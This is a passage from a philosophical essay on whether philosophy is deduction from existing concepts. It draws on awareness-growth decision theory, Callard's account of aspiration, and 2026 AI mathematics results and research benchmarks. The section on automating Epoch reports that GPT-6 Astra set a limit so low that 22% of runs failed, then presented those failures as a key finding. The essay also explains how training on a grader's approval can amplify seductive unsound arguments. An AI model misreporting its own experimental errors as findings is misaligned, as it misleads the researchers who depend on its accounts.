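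These theorems help the defender, because they describe cases in which experience determines which concept to form and two careful thinkers would form the same one. But they make the demanding assumptions that both agents have the same observations and divide them up well, and some sets of observations may have no natural latent at all. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that concepts have repeatedly changed their boundaries in the history of inquiry, and proposes a formal account of why they split, merge and get new names as experience accumulates. None of the theorems concerns values. A theory of this kind might show why anyone who had heard the whole group's stories would recognise one pattern in them, but it would not show that the pattern was morally wrong.

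### Beliefs about possibilities nobody had considered

Someone who acquires a new concept also has to fit it in with her existing beliefs. Decision theorists study this as awareness growth, in which a person comes to consider a possibility she had not considered before. The usual rule for learning, Bayesian updating, only rules possibilities out, but people also discover new ones, as Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Before he sailed, Columbus could have listed drowning, turning back and reaching India as possible outcomes, but not finding a new continent.

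Karni and Vierø propose that a person should take probability from her old possibilities in proportion. If P is her probability before her awareness grows and P⁺ her probability afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Suppose she thinks that tonight's film is a thriller with probability 0.6 or a comedy with probability 0.4. Then she remembers that it might be a drama and gives that 0.2. The rule divides the remaining 0.8 into 0.48 for a thriller and 0.32 for a comedy, so a thriller is still one and a half times as likely as a comedy. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give the drama.

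It seems sensible, but Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, show that it can fail. In one of their examples, a person whose French and German are poor realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so he probably chose an easy film, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Say that she began with 0.5 for each genre, now thinks the language is easy with probability 0.8, and gives a thriller a probability of 0.7 if it is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her new probability for a thriller is

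0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A thriller has gone from being as likely as a comedy to being about 1.6 times as likely, although she has observed nothing.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but the new distinction supplied a necessary link. This is their reply to the objection that she is only correcting careless reasoning, since she already knew about the owner. A lot of philosophy probably depends on new distinctions in the same way. Once she has the distinction, her conclusion follows from beliefs she held all along, so the computation view correctly describes how she reaches it, but that view needs a separate explanation of how she came to draw the distinction.

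One could also defend the rule by saying that her awareness grows first, without changing the ratios, and that she then learns something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing would explain the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the process into changing the set of possibilities and then extending one's beliefs to the new set. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

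The most useful proposal for a defender of the computation view is de Canson's in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On her account, the space of possibilities never grows. Someone given a wrapped book might assign 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to "something else". When she first hears of short stories, she splits the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for a remaining "something else". Her other probabilities need not change. Critics say nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a possibility they can't describe. De Canson replies that the recipient may have good evidence about it, for instance if the friend who gave her the book loves experimental literature.

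That seems right, and it means a philosopher can reasonably give a high probability to "the true theory of knowledge is one that nobody has thought of". But she can't deduce from this what the theory is. To divide "something else" into more specific possibilities, she has to draw a distinction. De Canson's account describes how a person's beliefs change when she draws one, but it doesn't explain how she finds it.

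Other work considers larger disruptions. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine and who assign those consequences a value in advance. In Schipper's (2025) model, a person who becomes aware of something new may replace her original probabilities entirely if she wasn't fully confident in them. He suggests the model may suit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change what a person cares about as well as what she knows.

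### Reasoning towards a value one doesn't have

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can acquire new values by reasoning. Her main example is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student doesn't yet enjoy it much and may have to bribe herself to stay awake until the end of a symphony. If she wanted only a good grade, she would fully understand her reason for taking the class. But she also suspects that the music has a value she can't yet hear, and she is working to become someone who can. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic". It moves the student now, although she expects to understand it properly only later.

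Callard presents this as a way out of a dilemma. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, it doesn't seem really new. If it doesn't follow from them, its arrival looks like something that happened to her rather than something she did. The computation view seems committed to saying that the new value follows from the old ones. Callard thinks the student's progress is rational even though her old values didn't contain the new one.

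The defender can reply that the student must already have been disposed to acquire the value. It was true from the beginning that she would come to love Bach if she listened carefully for a year, so this disposition was part of her starting point. Yudkowsky's idea that morality specifies how it may change leads to the same reply.

The problem with this reply is that it fits any change of mind. A man who comes to adore a cult leader after six months of isolation and little sleep was also disposed to do so under those conditions. A program can produce any finite record of a person's opinions by storing the list and printing it, even if the person formed every opinion by tossing a coin. If every change of mind counts as the output of some disposition, no change of mind could be evidence against the computation view, and the view is uninformative about philosophy.

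To make the view refutable, its defenders would have to specify the starting point and the permitted kinds of change before they know the outcome. An investigator could then randomly assign similar students to a teacher who loves Bach or one who loves John Coltrane. If interviews beforehand predicted what each student would love a few years later, whichever teacher she had, that would be good evidence that the value was implicit in her from the start. If what the students loved depended mostly on the teacher, and each group came to think that the other had missed what matters in music, that would be evidence that the starting point left the question open.

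The defender wants to permit the music student's change and exclude the cult member's, but it is hard to find a rule that does both. She could count only changes a person would approve of beforehand, but the student can't properly judge a value she doesn't yet grasp. Counting changes a person approves of afterwards would let in the cult member, who is delighted with the result. On Callard's account, the student measures her progress by the person she is trying to become. That standard is not among the values she starts with, so a defender who relies on it has given up the strong form of the view.

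## Should an AI that excels at mathematics also excel at philosophy?

If philosophical doubt is a kind of logical uncertainty, a reasoner who becomes much better at drawing consequences should also become better at philosophy. AI systems now make it possible to check this prediction. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it became clear from about mid-May 2026 that these systems could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. People disagree about whether philosophical skill will follow.

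### One more science

Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy gives a reason to think that an AI that excels at mathematics will also excel at philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an essay from April 2026, describes his view that philosophy and mathematics are both sciences, though not natural ones. On this view, philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, so theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through visionary leaps.

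If philosophy uses the same methods as the sciences, an AI that can carry out those methods in the sciences should also be able to do so in philosophy, and many copies of it could work on small parts of a philosophical problem at once. But two fields may use the same methods in very different proportions, so skill in one may not carry over to the other. An AI that was excellent at proofs but poor at judging which of two theories explains more would do well in a field that depends mostly on proof and badly in one that depends mostly on such judgements.

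Williamson denies that our concepts contain the answers to philosophical questions, so he and a defender of the computation view would have different reasons for expecting an AI that excels at mathematics to excel at philosophy too. If AI systems do become excellent philosophers, that alone won't show which reason is correct.

### No formal account of philosophy

According to the essay, Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. It quotes a 2023 remark by Dai that we understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. A reply to the essay argues that logic and set theory give us an account of mathematics, and that Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations gives us one of science. Both accounts are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like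 them. According to the reply, understanding a field this well helps people formalise it, make faster progress in it and improve AI systems' competence at it.

Logical induction fills only part of this gap because someone has to supply its language and proofs, and much of philosophy consists of arguing about what those should be.

Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down the rules of modern logic, so the argument can't be that doing a subject well requires a formal account of it. But a formal account does make it possible to check an answer mechanically, and this may be what matters most for training an AI.

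Another reader of the essay saw a deeper difference. Geometers can define points and lines and then do geometry, which would be very hard if they kept debating what points are. Philosophers also study how people make categories, and they have to use categories to do it. The essay's author replied that the other sciences also depend on words and concepts, so the difference may be only one of degree. The history of the word "atom" supports this reply, since physicists also had to revise a basic concept. But they could then use experiments to check whether the revised concept helped.

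In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai repeated his long-standing complaint that almost nobody works on this problem. One reader replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that he expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify, the reader's best example was why people do things, which is an empirical question. To the extent that philosophy depends on such questions, an AI could be perfect at deduction and still lack the evidence it needs.

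In a 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought, Dai discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The interview also covered whether people need to understand the nature of philosophy before they can trust AI systems with questions about the long-run future.

### What the mathematical results contain

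If the machines solved these problems only by combining known ideas, we can learn little from their success about whether they could supply a concept that philosophy lacks. Mathematicians have begun to examine the proofs to see whether they contain new ideas.

The mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and computer science, including one he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He noticed that AI systems had found counterexamples for nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved, although they could also find difficult proofs. He doubted that they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have let them produce far more results.

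Gowers points out that it isn't obvious what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The negation of this theorem says that for every number N, some odd number above N is not the sum of three primes. Formally, then, Vinogradov found a counterexample to the negation, an N above which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Nobody would describe his work that way, because the difficulty lay in showing that an arbitrary large odd number is the sum of three primes, and the choice of N was an afterthought. We therefore can't tell from the logical form of a result what kind of thinking produced it.

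Gettier's paper also consisted of counterexamples, so a talent for finding them would be valuable in philosophy. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, notes that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, was quick to check once an AI had found it. To check Gettier's counterexamples, however, a reader has to judge whether Smith's justified true belief is knowledge.

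The same essay sorts the AI results up to August 2026 into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, fits both categories. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, but an AI refuted it using algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. Schneier and his co-author think an expert in that field would probably have succeeded if she had looked for a counterexample, but no such expert had a reason to try. They call both the decision to look for a counterexample and the unexpected connection forms of creativity. They had not yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, though they expected this to happen sooner rather than later.

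Their judgement predates the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November. Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a network with the lowest total weight. They credited its main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The algorithm shows that AI can do more in mathematics than find counterexamples, but we can't tell from their statement whether the model's ideas included a new concept.

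In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers observed that an AI's clever argument often turns out to have precedents. He added that a lot of good human mathematics also comes from combining existing knowledge and techniques. The same is true of some good philosophy, such as Parfit's argument about growing populations. If recombination is enough for most of mathematics, it may be enough for a good part of philosophy.

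In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that academic mathematics aims at understanding as well as answers. He thinks the two can't be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This applies even more to philosophy. Someone who asked an AI whether knowledge is justified true belief could get a correct "no" and be no closer to knowing what to ask next.

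### Work that no program can mark

Tests of open-ended research give some idea of how AI systems perform when there is no proof to check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

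A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly. They asked AI agents to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covers only one technique. However, the agents could check their ideas by experiment, so the lack of a check can't fully explain the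 result.

Skill doesn't carry over evenly, even between fields where answers can be checked well. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gap is small, but it is a reason not to treat mathematical skill as a measure of general reasoning.

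### How good is AI at philosophy now?

The direct evidence is much thinner. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates the models' answers to philosophical questions below those of PhD students and above those of most undergraduates. A summary of Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill calls ChatGPT "absurdly useful" for analytic philosophy. Neither assessment comes from a controlled test. A tool can also be very useful without being a good philosopher itself, if the expert using it knows which of its suggestions to discard.

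Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his arguments is that evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, yet they have acquired some philosophical knowledge through their general reasoning ability. An AI with more of that ability might acquire more knowledge. He accepts that reflection may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case a reasoner who started with the wrong intuitions could remain wrong.

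He also argues that if moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI should find them more easily, because what people would value is verifiable. This argument bears directly on the computation view, but it is too optimistic, since nobody can run Gloor's retreat by the lake or tell by watching when a person's reflection is over.

A better test would use discoveries that philosophers have already made. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1963 and ask it for a counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Judges who don't know where the answers came from would then evaluate them. If the model produced cases like Smith's, that would be good evidence that anyone who reasoned well enough with the concepts of the time could have found the counterexample.

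### Learning from answers that someone can check

If AI systems turn out to be much worse at philosophy than at mathematics, the obvious explanation is that mathematics has answers to train on. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times while a program checks each proof, and training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct proofs more likely. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called the Navier–Stokes solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits in one relevant respect, since a proof checker settles whether a proof is valid just as the rules of chess settle who has won.

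Suppose instead that a philosopher grades the answers, and that half of a model's arguments are sound and half are unsound but seductive. If she approves 70% of the sound arguments and 80% of the unsound ones, training on her approval will make the unsound ones more common, and more training will make the problem worse. She could still be a good judge of ordinary philosophy, because few people set out to exploit this weakness.

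In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, agrees that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Researchers can check forecasts against later events, and can practise on short-term ones, but they never get such feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. People can observe which views become popular, but that doesn't show which views are right. He still expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be capable of good philosophy by default, since systems better than people at everything would be better at this too.

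Carlsmith worries more about whether AIs would be disposed to do philosophy in a way that people would endorse. He thinks much of philosophy extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to that case, but people may still care that it is done their way. Teaching an AI to do this would then be less like teaching it science and more like bringing it up in a culture. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which mostly matches honesty but differs in unusual cases. On the computation view, such an AI could calculate perfectly and still give people the wrong answers, because it started from a different concept.

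Dai replied that Carlsmith had underestimated the difficulties. Human judgements don't seem safe as a training signal for a system that is superhumanly good at satisfying them. Much human philosophy must also be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree, so it isn't clear whose philosophy an AI should learn.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to manage without a proof checker. In one, philosophers grade the first AI systems, the best of those grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on graders being able to recognise philosophy better than their own. On the Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. With a 5% chance of going wrong at each stage, the chance of getting through ten stages safely is about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

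The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AI systems to reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuitions or simplicity. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the best of them. This would expose approaches that are bad everywhere. But two approaches could score equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about population ethics, just as plus and quus agree on all small sums but differ on larger ones.

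### What a gap would mean for the computation view

If an AI excelled at mathematics but did philosophy poorly, that alone would not refute the computation view. The AI might lack human starting points, or its developers might have had no reliable way to train it in philosophy. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a defender could always use one of them, the view would be untestable. Carlsmith's essay shows how easily this could happen, because when two philosophers disagree about a case, it is often unclear whether they started with different concepts or refined the same one differently.

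Neither excuse applies to philosophical tasks with stated premises and checkable answers. Someone could give an AI Arrhenius's five conditions without his proof and ask whether any ranking of populations satisfies them all. A system that can solve famous open problems should be able to find the contradiction. If systems succeeded at such tasks but could not say which condition to give up, the computation view would describe the deduction well but would not explain the choice of premises.

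Mathematics also offers a test of whether skill at drawing consequences leads to new concepts. If AI systems kept proving hard theorems for years without developing a new theory, a lack of checkable proofs could not explain the failure, but the training method might. Training can reward a proof as soon as a program has checked it, whereas the value of a new concept may become clear only years later, through theorems that nobody had thought of when it was introduced.
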